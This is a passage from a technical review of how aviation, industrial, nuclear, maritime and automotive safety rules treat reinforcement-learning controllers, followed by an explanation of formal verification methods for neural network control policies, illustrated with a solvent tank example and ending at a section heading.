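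EASA began moving from guidance to rules on 10 November 2025 with NPA 2025-07. A notice of proposed amendment (NPA) is EASA's formal draft of new regulatory material, and this one responds to the European Union's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that it covers supervised and unsupervised learning and that EASA expects to extend it to reinforcement learning later. Comments closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not yet published its replies, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). A second proposal, which is to apply the general framework to specific aviation domains, was still to come.

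EASA added reinforcement learning to its guidance on 3 June 2026 with Proposed Issue 03. EASA calls it the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap, and a period of consolidation follows. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the blogger mefby's summary of its opening chapters, quotes EASA's caveat that the objectives do "not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance".

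Those chapters accept that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system, because there are too many possible inputs. EASA limits the uncertainty by having the applicant declare the conditions in which the system may operate. This declared domain serves as a "proxy" for the missing traceability. An assessor who cannot trace an output to a requirement can at least establish that the system was operating in conditions its developers had prepared and tested it for. Assurance then depends on showing that the training data, scenarios or knowledge base are correct, complete and representative.

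In rough outline, developers applying these principles to the solvent tank would first declare a domain, say levels from 0 to 1.4 metres and inflows up to 10 litres a second, with a valve that responds within two seconds. They would show that the simulator matches the real tank throughout that domain and that training included the rare combinations, such as a full inflow when the level is already at 1.3 metres. They would have to test or prove the level limit directly, because a high reward would not count as evidence for it. Finally, they would repeat the checks on the frozen policy as installed. The declared domain also needs some care because, unlike a runway detector, which has no effect on the weather, a poor policy can push the tank out of its domain.

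Two other ideas in the draft could help DRL. mefby reports that the required assurance level could drop by one step for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall, though never where a failure would be catastrophic. Developers could also gather experience in "shadow operations", where the system runs on real data. Shadow operation is a limited test of a policy if another controller is moving the valve, because the log then contains the states that controller produced rather than those the policy's own decisions would have produced.

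### The FAA's position

The FAA has published principles but has so far left most of the detailed objectives to others. Its 2024 roadmap commits it to working within existing safety requirements, introducing AI gradually (starting with lower-risk uses), and relying on industry consensus standards where it can. ARP6983 is the obvious candidate, and the FAA could recognise it as it does DO-178C. Until it does, an American manufacturer with a learned component has to agree with the agency, case by case, on what evidence to provide.

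*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a final report on official research conducted from September 2021 to September 2024, describes great potential in autonomous flight control and collision avoidance, but also "uncertainty around how to employ them and certify them confidently". If ARP6983 is published with the scope the committee presented, FAA recognition of it would not directly help certify a DRL policy.

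### Whether the rules cause the delay

The case against the rules is strongest for small policies. Suppose a frozen network with three inputs performs a level C function, and its developers can prove that it meets its safety requirement. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, already lets applicants use mathematical proof in place of some tests. But DO-178C still calls for low-level requirements and traceable code at level C, and ED-324 excludes the policy because of how its developers trained it, even with that proof. They would have to negotiate an exception or wait for issue 2. Few companies would start a years-long certification programme on that basis, so the lack of a standard can discourage projects long before an assessor sees them.

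But when a design has features that the normal rules do not cover, the authorities can write a special condition for approving it. *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, a consultation document from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, does this for machine learning on the grounds that the present specifications for small aeroplanes are inadequate. It draws on EASA's framework, including learning assurance, so an applicant could do without the missing standard but would still need much of the same evidence.

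The rules are also lenient in some areas where DRL could already be used. At level D, DO-178C requires neither low-level requirements nor structural coverage, so a frozen policy could in principle qualify by passing tests of its high-level requirements. DRL can also serve as a design tool. EASA (2026) told Asia-Pacific authorities in September that tools may not need separate approval if someone fully and independently verifies their output. An engineer could use DRL to search for the tank controller's three PID gains and then check them by ordinary analysis. These options would not help much if a company wants DRL to fly the aircraft, but they show that the rules become strict only as the harm a failure could cause grows.

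The NASA report is better evidence that the technical problem is real. Because it is not a regulation, Agogino and colleagues were free to propose any evidence they thought useful, yet they covered only supervised learning and did not say how much evidence would suffice. EASA has sponsored a research project on generalisation, data completeness and model robustness, which it describes as central to making AI assurance practicable. It would have less need to pay for this research if it already had adequate methods. The underlying difficulty, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, is that no finite set of tests can certify a network across a large input space, which is why researchers turned to formal proof.

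Both a technical problem and the certification rules delay the use of reinforcement learning in aviation. Even if EASA and the FAA opened every level to it tomorrow, the developers of a large policy for a level A function would still have no established way to show that it is safe, and the aircraft would stay on the ground. A reliable proof method would not remove the delay either, because developers would face years of committee work or a negotiated special condition before they could use it. The technical problem came first and explains most of the delay at levels A and B. The rules probably cause the most delay at level C, where a failure is less serious and a policy may be small enough to prove safe.

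## What the rules for plants, nuclear sites, ships and road vehicles accept

Outside aviation, most rules for safety-related electronics and software derive from IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998. Manufacturers use it to certify products, and committees have adapted it for process plants (IEC 61511), machinery (IEC 62061), nuclear power (IEC 61513), cars (ISO 26262) and railways (EN 50126 and its companions).

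Software once met much the same resistance as neural networks do now. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a Norwegian university course text, writes that before the 1980s plants ran their safety logic on electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, engineers objected that software was harder to understand and verify than wiring, that its faults could stay hidden until unusual conditions triggered them, that any change might introduce new faults, and that nobody agreed on how to develop it. IEC 61508 addressed these objections with rules for specifying, writing and checking code. But those rules are written for programs whose behaviour engineers designed and can trace, so they don't carry over to a network's 4,481 trained weights.

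### What a SIL demands

IEC 61508 applies its four safety integrity levels to individual safety functions, such as "close the inlet when the tank is too full". The permitted failure rate depends on how often the function has to act.

| Level | Function needed less than once a year | Function needed more often, or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Fails once in 10 to 100 demands | One dangerous failure in 100,000 to 1 million hours |
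| SIL 2 | Fails once in 100 to 1,000 demands | One in 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | Fails once in 1,000 to 10,000 demands | One in 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | Fails once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands | One in 100 million to 1 billion hours |

A hundred thousand hours is about 11 years, and a billion hours is about 114,000 years, far longer than anyone could test a policy. Some industries rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic, according to Lundteigen, though many railway signalling functions meet it.

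The figures work best for hardware that wears out at random. Software errors are systematic: the same conditions produce the same failure every time. IEC 61508 therefore also prescribes development methods that become stricter as the SIL rises. A frozen policy fails systematically too. If it wrongly holds the outlet valve half shut at a level of 1.32 metres and an inflow of 9.5 litres a second, it will do so whenever the tank reaches that state. Its failure rate depends on how often the tank reaches that state and on how many other such states nobody has found.

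Tables in Part 3 of the standard rate software techniques at each SIL. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a chip maker's blog post, reports that the standard does not recommend artificial intelligence above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. Developers can still use a technique that is not recommended if they justify it to the assessor. The entry also refers only to AI for correcting faults, and the current edition dates from 2010, before deep learning became common. Deleting the entry would therefore change little, since an assessor at SIL 2 would still expect a design that engineers can trace to its requirements.

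Plant builders usually assemble safety systems from products that already have a SIL certificate from an independent company such as TÜV or Exida. A certifier can assess a pressure sensor once for hundreds of plants, but a trained policy is normally specific to one plant, so each site's policy would need its own assessment.

### Running the plant and shutting it down

A process plant has a control system, which runs the plant from minute to minute, and a separate safety system, which shuts it down when the process becomes dangerous. The safety system has its own sensors, logic and valves, and normally does nothing. On the solvent tank, the control system would hold the level at 1 metre, and the safety system would close a shut-off valve on the inlet if its own sensor measured a level of 1.35 metres.

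The required SIL depends on how often the control system lets the level get that high. If the company tolerates one overflow in 2,000 years and the PID loop lets the level reach 1.35 metres once in 10 years, the safety function may fail once in 200 demands, which is SIL 2. If a DRL policy replaces the PID loop and lets the level reach 1.35 metres eight times in 10 years, the safety function may fail only once in 1,600 demands, which is SIL 3. The plant then has to pay for a better safety system and accept more shutdowns, but it doesn't have to prove anything about the policy's weights.

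This makes it far easier to get a learned policy accepted in the control system than in the safety system. A controller without a SIL is not claimed to fail dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, the weakest rate in the SIL 1 band. Operators also see its mistakes every day, whereas a safety function may sit idle for years before it is needed. And DRL has little to offer a safety function that only closes a valve at a fixed level. Yokogawa's reinforcement learning controller for chemical plants, for example, is part of the control system.

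The arrangement only works if the two systems are independent. If the policy and the shutdown logic read the same level sensor, one stuck float can make both fail. The process also needs a safe state that simple equipment can reach in time. Closing an inlet makes the tank safe, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Lundteigen points out that safety in many machines and railway signalling systems depends on control functions that work continuously, so those functions fall under the functional safety standards. A policy that performed such a function would need its own SIL.

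### Classifying AI by its job

In January 2024 the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published guidance on AI for this family of standards, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), better known as TR 5469. India adopted the text unchanged that June as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). TR 5469 is a technical report, so it sets no binding requirements. It acknowledges that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it.

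TR 5469 proposes an example of a classification based on what the AI does. The tank examples below are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the solvent tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A network decides when to close the inlet |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make decisions | A network checks the shutdown sensor for drift |
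| B1 | Helps to develop a safety function that can make decisions automatically | A network proposes shutdown logic for engineers to install |
| B2 | Helps with development only, with no automatic decisions | A network looks for gaps in the test plan |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A DRL policy operates the outlet valve |
| D | Outside the safety function, and isolated from it | A network on a separate computer forecasts solvent purchases |

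The text's example of level C is a technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. The DRL policy does this when it lets the tank level reach 1.35 metres more often. The classification allows learning only during development at levels A1 to C, while learning in service is possible at level D, where the AI cannot affect the safety function. Under this scheme, the policy on the outlet valve should be frozen even though a separate system protects the tank.

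A second scale sorts the technology into three classes. Developers can build and review Class I technology under existing standards. Class II needs additional methods to fill gaps in those standards, and for Class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough. One controller can contain technology from several classes. The library code that multiplies weights by inputs may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely Class II or III.

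Whether a system falls into Class II or Class III depends largely on verification. The developers of the three-input tank policy could argue for Class II if they could prove that the level stays within its limit and support the tank model with measurements. The case would be weaker for a policy that steers a vehicle from camera images, because even its requirements are hard to write down. The classification sets no maximum SIL, but it offers no route for Class III at usage levels A1 to C. ISO and the IEC have since started work on a technical specification, TS 22440, which is meant to set requirements, whereas TR 5469 only describes options.

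### What a British nuclear operator would have to show

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses Britain's nuclear sites, commissioned a more detailed assessment from the safety consultancy Adelard, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which reached its third version on 4 March. It is advice to the regulator and does not bind operators, but it gives a good idea of the questions they would face.

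Adelard sorts AI systems into four levels, mainly by autonomy: those that give information, those that give advice, those with limited control and those that are fully autonomous. Its examples of limited control include operating a single actuator and controlling the flow through a pipe, so the tank policy belongs at that level. Adelard recommends developing assurance methods for uses up to and including that level before attempting full autonomy.

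Even so, it judges that an AI component cannot currently reach the reliability of conventional software. British nuclear practice justifies computer-based systems with two kinds of evidence. The first is "production excellence", which shows that the developers followed good practice at every stage. The second is "independent confidence building measures", in which a separate team examines the finished system. Both are weaker for a neural network, because good practice for training is still unsettled and the independent team can often do little more than feed in inputs and check the outputs.

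For reinforcement learning, Adelard emphasises that the reward must represent the requirements well enough that meeting all of them earns the highest score. The tank reward described earlier fails this test, because a policy can make up the reward it loses when the tank overflows.

Adelard's position on simulators may cause DRL developers more trouble, because most industrial DRL depends on them. Adelard treats a simulated environment as training data and expects it to be hard to build confidence in a model trained only on such data, because nobody fully understands how small inaccuracies affect the result. Real records would help to check the simulator, but they contain few plant faults and sensor failures, which is often when a safety function matters most.

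Operators would have to document:

- what the component should do, and over what range of inputs;
- how it behaves outside that range;
- every output it can produce;
- how its behaviour may change over time;
- why the training and test data are relevant, trustworthy and sufficient.

They would also have to keep the data, the training process and the trained model under strict version control. Even reordering the training data can change the result, so Adelard expects almost any change to require complete revalidation. Adelard thinks continuous learning would be infeasible to justify in most cases and would limit it to applications that can tolerate anything the system might learn to do.

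Because the evidence for the AI component will be weak, the case for using it has to depend mostly on the surrounding system. An operator can argue that no output of the AI can cause harm, that other equipment or people will prevent the harm, or that the AI removes more risk than it adds. In the tank example, an overflow pipe that could carry the full inflow to a safe catch tank would support the first argument, because no valve position could then cause a spill.

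Adelard remarks that a random number generator would be equally safe behind a barrier that contains the policy. ONR also expects operators to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable, so the operator has to show that the AI is preferable to a conventional alternative. This makes a lack of benefit a regulatory obstacle in nuclear work as well as a commercial one. On a plain tank, where a PID loop already provides adequate control, DRL would probably be rejected on these grounds before anyone examined the network.

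Adelard's pessimism partly reflects image classifiers and chatbots, and two of its arguments are weaker for control systems. A DRL developer may not know the best valve position but can still state in one line that the level must never pass 1.4 metres. This weakens Adelard's argument that engineers who could specify the right behaviour for every input would write ordinary software instead. A simulator can also flag every overflow automatically, whereas Adelard expects people to have to review most test results. Its objection about gaps between tests does apply, because a network's output can change unexpectedly from one input to the next. Good behaviour at 1.30 and 1.35 metres therefore does not guarantee good behaviour at 1.32.

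### Ships: specific advice on reinforcement learning

Bureau Veritas is a classification society, a company that writes technical rules for ships and checks that they comply. Its guidance note NI 692, *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (October 2025), includes specific requirements for reinforcement learning. Developers should justify the reward function, describe the training environment and the available actions, and explain how they balance exploration (trying new actions) against using actions the policy has already learned. They should also guard against reward hacking and install "circuit breakers", which presumably means automatic cut-offs.

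NI 692 allows exploration in service. The operator should define a safe exploration zone, criteria for gradually enlarging it, and a limit on novel actions in each episode. On the solvent tank, the operator might let the policy experiment only between 0.95 and 1.05 metres, with at most five unfamiliar valve movements an hour. A qualified expert should supervise continuously, and operators must be able to stop or override the system at any time.

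These precautions are sensible, but NI 692 does not specify how large a safe zone may be or how to show that the policy cannot leave it. It lists mathematical proof as one possible validation method, alongside simulation, statistics and trials. Its example measures for decision-making models include success rate and cumulative reward, though a high reward does not rule out overflows. Developers propose their own acceptance criteria, which Bureau Veritas may reject.

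NI 692 has two other limits for a company that wants to put DRL in charge of a ship's engine or steering. It excludes the integration of machine learning into larger systems, where many hazards would arise, and continuous expert supervision could cost more than the policy saves.

### Cars and factory machines

ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, concentrates on faults and grades functions from ASIL A to ASIL D (the strictest). But a car's software can cause a crash even when it works exactly as its developers built it. For example, a DRL policy trained mostly on dry roads might brake too late on ice even if every sensor and chip is working. The National Academies explain that a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as intended but encounter situations they can't handle.

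ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends this approach to AI. According to Adelard's summary, it covers random hardware errors, systematic errors and "output insufficiencies", which would include the late braking. Developers use a set of safety-related properties to argue that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. This suits DRL better than a requirement to trace each weight, because developers can support the argument with tests, limits on the policy's actions and evidence about the simulator, though they still have to produce that evidence.

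For factory machines, the EU Machinery Regulation of 2023 is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", so the manufacturer cannot simply declare that they comply. It is unclear whether this wording includes a frozen policy, which evolved during training but no longer does. Because the requirement covers only components that perform safety functions, a policy that just adjusts a conveyor's speed to save energy, on a machine with a conventional emergency stop, would normally fall outside it.

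### Where the sectors differ

| Document | Does it name reinforcement learning? | Does it allow learning in service? | Highest assurance level for a learned component |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010), general industry | No, only artificial intelligence | Not addressed | Neutral at SIL 1, not recommended above it |
| TR 5469 (2024), general industry | Its classification depends on use, not training method | Only where the AI cannot affect the safety function | No SIL limit, but no route for Class III at levels A1 to C |
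| Adelard's report for ONR (2026), nuclear | Yes, briefly | Only if the system can tolerate any resulting behaviour | None set; it considers conventional reliability out of reach |
| NI 692 (2025), ships | Yes, with specific requirements | Yes, under expert supervision | No SIL-type levels |
| EU Machinery Regulation (2023), machinery | No, only machine learning | Yes, with independent assessment of safety components | No fixed limit |

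The table omits ISO/PAS 8800 because Adelard's summary of it does not give enough information to answer these questions. Aviation's planned standard is stricter than any of the documents listed because it excludes reinforcement learning and covers software only up to level C.

The lack of a fixed limit does not amount to permission, because none of these documents specifies how much evidence a manufacturer would need for an assessor to accept a DRL safety function at SIL 3. NI 692 is the most open to learning in service, but it does not tie its requirements to a failure rate, so a company could satisfy it and still have no figure to put into a SIL calculation.

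For ordinary process control, the rules explain much less of the delay. A refinery can put a policy in its control system without certifying the network to any SIL, if an independent safety system can handle the policy's mistakes. DRL is still rare there, more likely because simulators are expensive and PID and MPC work well. Verification still affects cost, because a plant that cannot estimate how often its policy will trigger a shutdown has to assume a high rate and may have to buy a SIL 3 safety function where SIL 2 would have been enough.

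## How a neural network controller is proved safe, and why the cost grows

If a trained policy will perform a safety function by itself, its developers need evidence about states that nobody has tested. A mathematical proof can provide this evidence because it covers every input in a stated range. Computers can produce such proofs, but the computation required can rise steeply with the size of the network, the number of inputs and the number of decisions the proof must cover.

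### Proofs about a single decision

Marzari and colleagues call a proof about one decision of the policy step-wise verification. It starts from the network *f*, a set *X* of inputs and a set *Y* of unsafe outputs, and asks:

Is there an *x* in *X* with *f*(*x*) in *Y*?

One requirement for the solvent tank is that the valve must be fully open whenever the level is at least 1.3 metres and not falling. *X* then contains every combination of a level from 1.3 to 1.4 metres, a rate of change from 0 to 10 millimetres a second and an inflow from 0 to 10 litres a second. *Y* contains every valve position below 1. The policy violates the requirement if even one input in *X* produces an output in *Y*. Otherwise, it meets the requirement in all of the infinitely many states in *X*.

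One way to answer the question is constraint solving. The solver writes the network as a list of equations, adds the conditions that *x* lies in *X* and *f*(*x*) in *Y*, and searches for numbers that satisfy them all. For a ReLU network and simple sets, only the ReLU units are nonlinear, and the simplex method has long solved linear problems quickly. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to ReLU units. The program gives each unit one variable for its sum and another for its output, allows the two to be inconsistent temporarily, and repairs the inconsistencies one at a time. If repairs don't settle a unit, the program splits the problem into a case where the unit passes on its sum and a case where it outputs zero. Any solution is a counterexample, a specific state in which the policy breaks the requirement, which developers can use to find out what went wrong.

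The other way is bound propagation. The tool starts with the range of each input and calculates, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each unit's output. If the final range does not overlap *Y*, the requirement holds. If it does, the result may be inconclusive, because the calculated range is usually wider than the true one.

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) defines the terms used to compare such methods. A method is *sound* if a property holds whenever the method reports that it does. It is *complete* if it never answers "unknown" and every violation it reports is real. Soundness matters more to a safety assessor, because an unsound method could approve a dangerous policy, while an incomplete one only fails to approve some safe policies. Reluplex is sound and complete in exact arithmetic, but the software used faster floating-point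 arithmetic, which rounds its results. Katz and colleagues left stronger protection against rounding errors to future work.

A network with one input and two ReLU units is enough to show how bounding works and where it fails. Let

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), with *x* between −1 and 1

and suppose the requirement is that *y* is at most 1.5. Each unit outputs something between 0 and 1, so adding the two ranges gives *y* at most 2, which doesn't prove the requirement. In fact *y* is just the size of *x* without its sign, so it never exceeds 1. The calculation missed this because it allowed both units to output 1 together, which would require *x* to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

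Splitting the range at *x* = 0 solves the problem. For *x* from 0 to 1, the first unit outputs at most 1 and the second outputs 0, so *y* is at most 1. By symmetry, *y* is also at most 1 in the other half. It therefore stays below 1.5 over the whole range, and the requirement holds. Researchers call this routine of bounding, splitting and bounding again *branch and bound*.

Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. A ReLU unit is undecided if its sum *z* can be either negative or positive, say anywhere from *l* (below zero) to *u* (above zero). Kwiatkowska and Zhang, in *When to Trust AI*, explain how tools then enclose the unit between straight lines. The upper line is

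ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*) / (*u* − *l*)

In the example this gives ReLU(*x*) ≤ (1 + *x*)/2 and ReLU(−*x*) ≤ (1 − *x*)/2. Adding these bounds cancels *x* and shows that *y* is at most 1, without any split. Units that are on or off over the whole range need no approximation, so all of the error comes from the undecided ones.

### Why *n* undecided units can need 2ⁿ cases

Each undecided unit has two possible states, so a solver that splits on all *n* of them may have to check up to 2ⁿ cases. Ten units give 1,024 cases, and the 128 units of the tank policy would give about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Katz and colleagues note that solvers that simply work through the cases run into this growth in practice too. Better solvers rule out most cases early. For example, Reluplex left many of the units unsplit on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units.

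However, Katz and colleagues also argued that the step-wise problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check by running the network on it, but finding one is as hard as solving any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Unless all such problems have fast algorithms (P = NP), no method can solve every instance in time that grows only as a power of the network's size.

The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find a choice of true and false for each letter that satisfies every clause. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, 1 − *x* computes "not *x*", and one ReLU unit is enough to compute "or":

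or(*a*, *b*, *c*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − *c*)

The result is 1 if at least one of the three inputs is 1, and 0 if all of them are 0. The output unit adds up the results for all *m* clauses, so the network can output *m* only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for verifying networks would therefore also be a fast method for solving 3-SAT, which is NP-complete.

This works only if every input is 0 or 1, whereas a network accepts any number in between. Katz and colleagues added units that were supposed to force each input to within a tiny distance ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out that an input of 2ε passes this check too, so the original proof has a gap. They closed it with a different condition:

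ReLU(½ − *x*) + ReLU(*x* − ½) = ½

This holds only at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1. The left side is the two-unit example from above, shifted by a half. The straight-line bounds that worked there don't help, because for every *x* from 0 to 1 they allow the left side to be as high as ½. They can't rule out any of these values, so the solver has to split the problem into cases, and with 50 such inputs there are 2⁵⁰ combinations.

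Sälzer and Lange also proved that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. But it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, which here needs as many inputs as the puzzle has letters. The tank policy has only three inputs, so each of its two layers can multiply the number of regions in the input space by at most 43,745, for a total of about 1.9 billion. A computer can work through that many, and bounding removes most of them. A policy that steers from a camera image may have many thousands of inputs, too many for this count to give a useful limit. NP-completeness is therefore a poor explanation for why a plant hasn't verified a small level controller, but a much better one for why vision-based policies are hard to verify.

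Some policies use smooth functions in place of ReLU, and for these it is not certain that any algorithm always finishes with the right answer. *Verisig* (2018) proves that such an algorithm exists for networks with a single hidden layer. For deeper networks, the proof depends on Schanuel's conjecture, a statement in number theory about exponentials.

### From one decision to the closed loop

The tank can still overflow even if a step-wise proof is correct. Suppose a solver has proved that the policy meets the tank requirement, including its exception for a falling level. The policy acts once a second, and the inflow is 10 litres a second. With the level at 1.3 metres and rising, the policy opens the valve fully, and the level drops by about 1.5 millimetres over the next second. Because the level is now falling, the requirement allows the policy to shut the valve, which raises the level by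 10 millimetres over the following second. If the policy keeps alternating, the level rises by about 8.5 millimetres every two seconds and passes 1.4 metres in less than half a minute, although every decision met the requirement.

Multi-step verification covers the whole closed loop, usually by calculating *reachable sets*. The first set contains all the starting states, and each later set contains every state the closed loop can reach from the previous set. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that many steps. Tools can rarely calculate the exact sets, so they calculate larger ones guaranteed to contain them. This keeps the method sound, but the excess can grow at every step.

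Take a system in which *x* is the distance from the target and the controller corrects half of it each time:

*x*′ = *x* + *u*, with *u* = −0.5*x*

The true distance halves at every step. Suppose a tool bounds the controller's output *u* separately. If *x* lies between −1 and 1, then *u* lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and adding the two ranges puts *x*′ between −1.5 and 1.5, so the computed range grows by half.

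| Steps | True range of *x* | Range if the tool treats *x* and *u* as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 |
| 5 | ±0.031 | ±7.6 |
| 10 | ±0.00098 | ±57.7 |

After ten steps the calculated range is about 59,000 times too wide. With a safety limit of 1.2, the tool would already fail to prove the system safe after one step. The calculation includes cases that never occur, such as *x* = 1 with *u* = 0.5, where the controller pushes away from the target. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, describe this as treating the controller as an adversary.

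A better tool keeps track of how *u* depends on *x*. In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) bound the network's output above and below by linear functions of its input, then substitute those bounds into the plant's equation. Suppose the tool can show that the network's output is always within 0.05 of −0.5*x*. A range of ±*w* then becomes ±(0.5*w* + 0.05) after one step. Starting from ±1, the range shrinks to about ±0.101 after ten steps.

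The tool has to recalculate these lines at every step, and they fit a curved function badly over a wide range. Everett and colleagues therefore divide the starting set into smaller pieces and analyse each separately. Their bounds were five times tighter than an earlier method's and took 1/150 of the computing time. But the number of pieces rises quickly with the number of variables. Ten slices per variable make 1,000 pieces for three variables and 10 billion for ten. Jafarpour and colleagues found that many methods that keep the dependence are too slow for large systems. Their tool keeps only the straight-line part of the dependence, which let them analyse a platoon of vehicles with up to 200 variables.

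Another source of error, called the wrapping effect, comes from the shape used to store the sets. Many tools store each set as a box because boxes are easy to calculate with. For example, if a system rotates its state by 45 degrees at every step, a square set needs a box about 1.41 times as wide after the first step. The tool then rotates this larger box at the next step. After ten steps the box is 32 times too wide, although the true set has not grown.

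In *TTT*, Sidrane and Tumova (2024) reduce the wrapping effect by calculating several steps at once, without a box in between. The solver must then handle several copies of the network and the plant in a single problem. Ten steps of the tank policy would contain up to 1,280 undecided units. If one step has *m* variables for the solver to decide, the solving time for *n* steps can grow as 2ⁿᵐ in the worst case. Their program combines as many steps as a time budget allows. It was about as accurate as an earlier hand-tuned method and took 20–70% less time, but it doesn't change how the worst case grows.

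Developers can also reduce the computation a proof needs by proving a narrower claim. According to *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), the complexity of exact sets grows with the number of undecided units over all the steps, which depends on the size of the network, the number of steps and the size of the starting set. A proof that starts from levels between 0.99 and 1.01 metres is therefore easier than one that starts anywhere below 1.3 metres. But the narrower proof doesn't cover the tank after an upset pushes the level outside that range, which is when operators most need the guarantee.

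### Proofs that cover unlimited time

At one decision a second, ten steps cover only ten seconds, while a plant may run for months. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, proved that no algorithm can decide for every policy and plant whether the closed loop will ever reach an unsafe state. They built a ReLU network with three inputs and six hidden layers that carries out one step of a very simple computer with a short program and two counters. The "plant" only feeds the network's output back as its next input. The closed loop reaches the unsafe state exactly when the program stops, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop. This rules out a method that works for all systems, but a proof for one particular tank can still be easy.

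One approach is to calculate reachable sets until they stop growing. In the halving example, the true range after one step is ±0.5, which lies inside the starting range of ±1. No new states can appear later, so a single step proves that the system never leaves ±1. If the ranges for *x* and *u* were treated as independent, the sets would grow forever and the method would never finish. Bacci (2021), in *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used this approach for trained policies and compared boxes with octagons and other shapes, since a closer fit adds fewer states that the system can't reach.

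*K-induction* follows the system from its starting states for only *k* steps, checking that each is safe. The solver then searches for any *k* consecutive safe steps, starting from any state, that lead directly to an unsafe one. If there are none, the system can never become unsafe. Suppose a slow valve makes each new error half the error before last, and the limit is ±1. With *k* = 1 the check fails, because the present error may be 0.8 while the one before it was 10, which makes the next one 5. With *k* = 2 the last two errors are both within ±1, so the next is within ±0.5 and the proof succeeds.

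*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) adds k-induction to the tool whiRL 2.0. The previous version could find violations within a few steps but, without very strong assumptions, could not prove that none would occur later. If a check fails, the counterexample may start from a state the system never reaches. Developers must then either find a rule that excludes such states or increase *k*, which adds another copy of the network each time.

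A *barrier certificate* is a formula *B* that separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. It has to meet three conditions:

- *B* is zero or less in every starting state;
- *B* is above zero in every unsafe state;
- if *B* is zero or less now, it is still zero or less after the next step.

Without the exception, the tank's rule is that the valve must be fully open whenever the level is at or above 1.3 metres. The level starts below 1.3 metres, and *B* is *h* − 1.31. From any level below 1.3 metres, the tank can rise by at most 10 millimetres in a second even with the valve shut, so it stays at or below 1.31 metres. Between 1.3 and 1.31 metres, the open valve lets out more than the maximum inflow, so the level falls. The level therefore never passes 1.31 metres, provided the valve responds at once. The proof needs only one fact about the network, that it fully opens the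 valve at or above 1.3 metres, and a step-wise tool can establish this.

A *Lyapunov function* is similar but proves that the system returns to its target. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and its value falls with every step. In the halving example, *x*² is a Lyapunov function because each step reduces it to a quarter of its previous value.

The tank was easy because its physics can be written in one line and the open valve has spare capacity. For an aircraft or a reactor, there may be no obvious formula for the certificate, so researchers train a second network to serve as one and then have to verify that network too. Marzari and colleagues conclude that such methods shift the burden of verification rather than remove it.

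A fixed limit alone cannot express a timing requirement such as "whenever the level passes 1.3 metres, it must be back below 1.2 metres within 60 seconds". Engineers can write this in linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. A tool translates the requirement into an automaton, a small machine that tracks whether a deadline is running and for how long. The tool then checks a *product model*, in which each state combines a state of the plant with a state of the automaton. If the tool divides the tank level into 1,000 cells and the automaton needs about 60 states, the product model has 60,000 states. Three such rules with separate timers could raise that to 216 million.

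In their survey, Marzari and colleagues classify verification methods by whether they are formal or probabilistic, whether they cover a single step or many, and how strong a guarantee they give. Only 3 of the 17 entries in their main table cover many steps. One uses Lyapunov functions and gives a formal guarantee, and the other two give probabilistic ones. The table is incomplete, since it omits whiRL 2.0 and the method of Everett and colleagues, which the survey covers in its text. But the most mature tools are still for single-step verification, which is the easier problem. Those tools have an international competition, whereas Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for multi-step verification.

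Some step-wise tools map every input that leads to an unsafe output. This is harder than finding one counterexample, but it can show developers where the policy needs more training or where a backup controller should take over.

### When the guarantee is a probability

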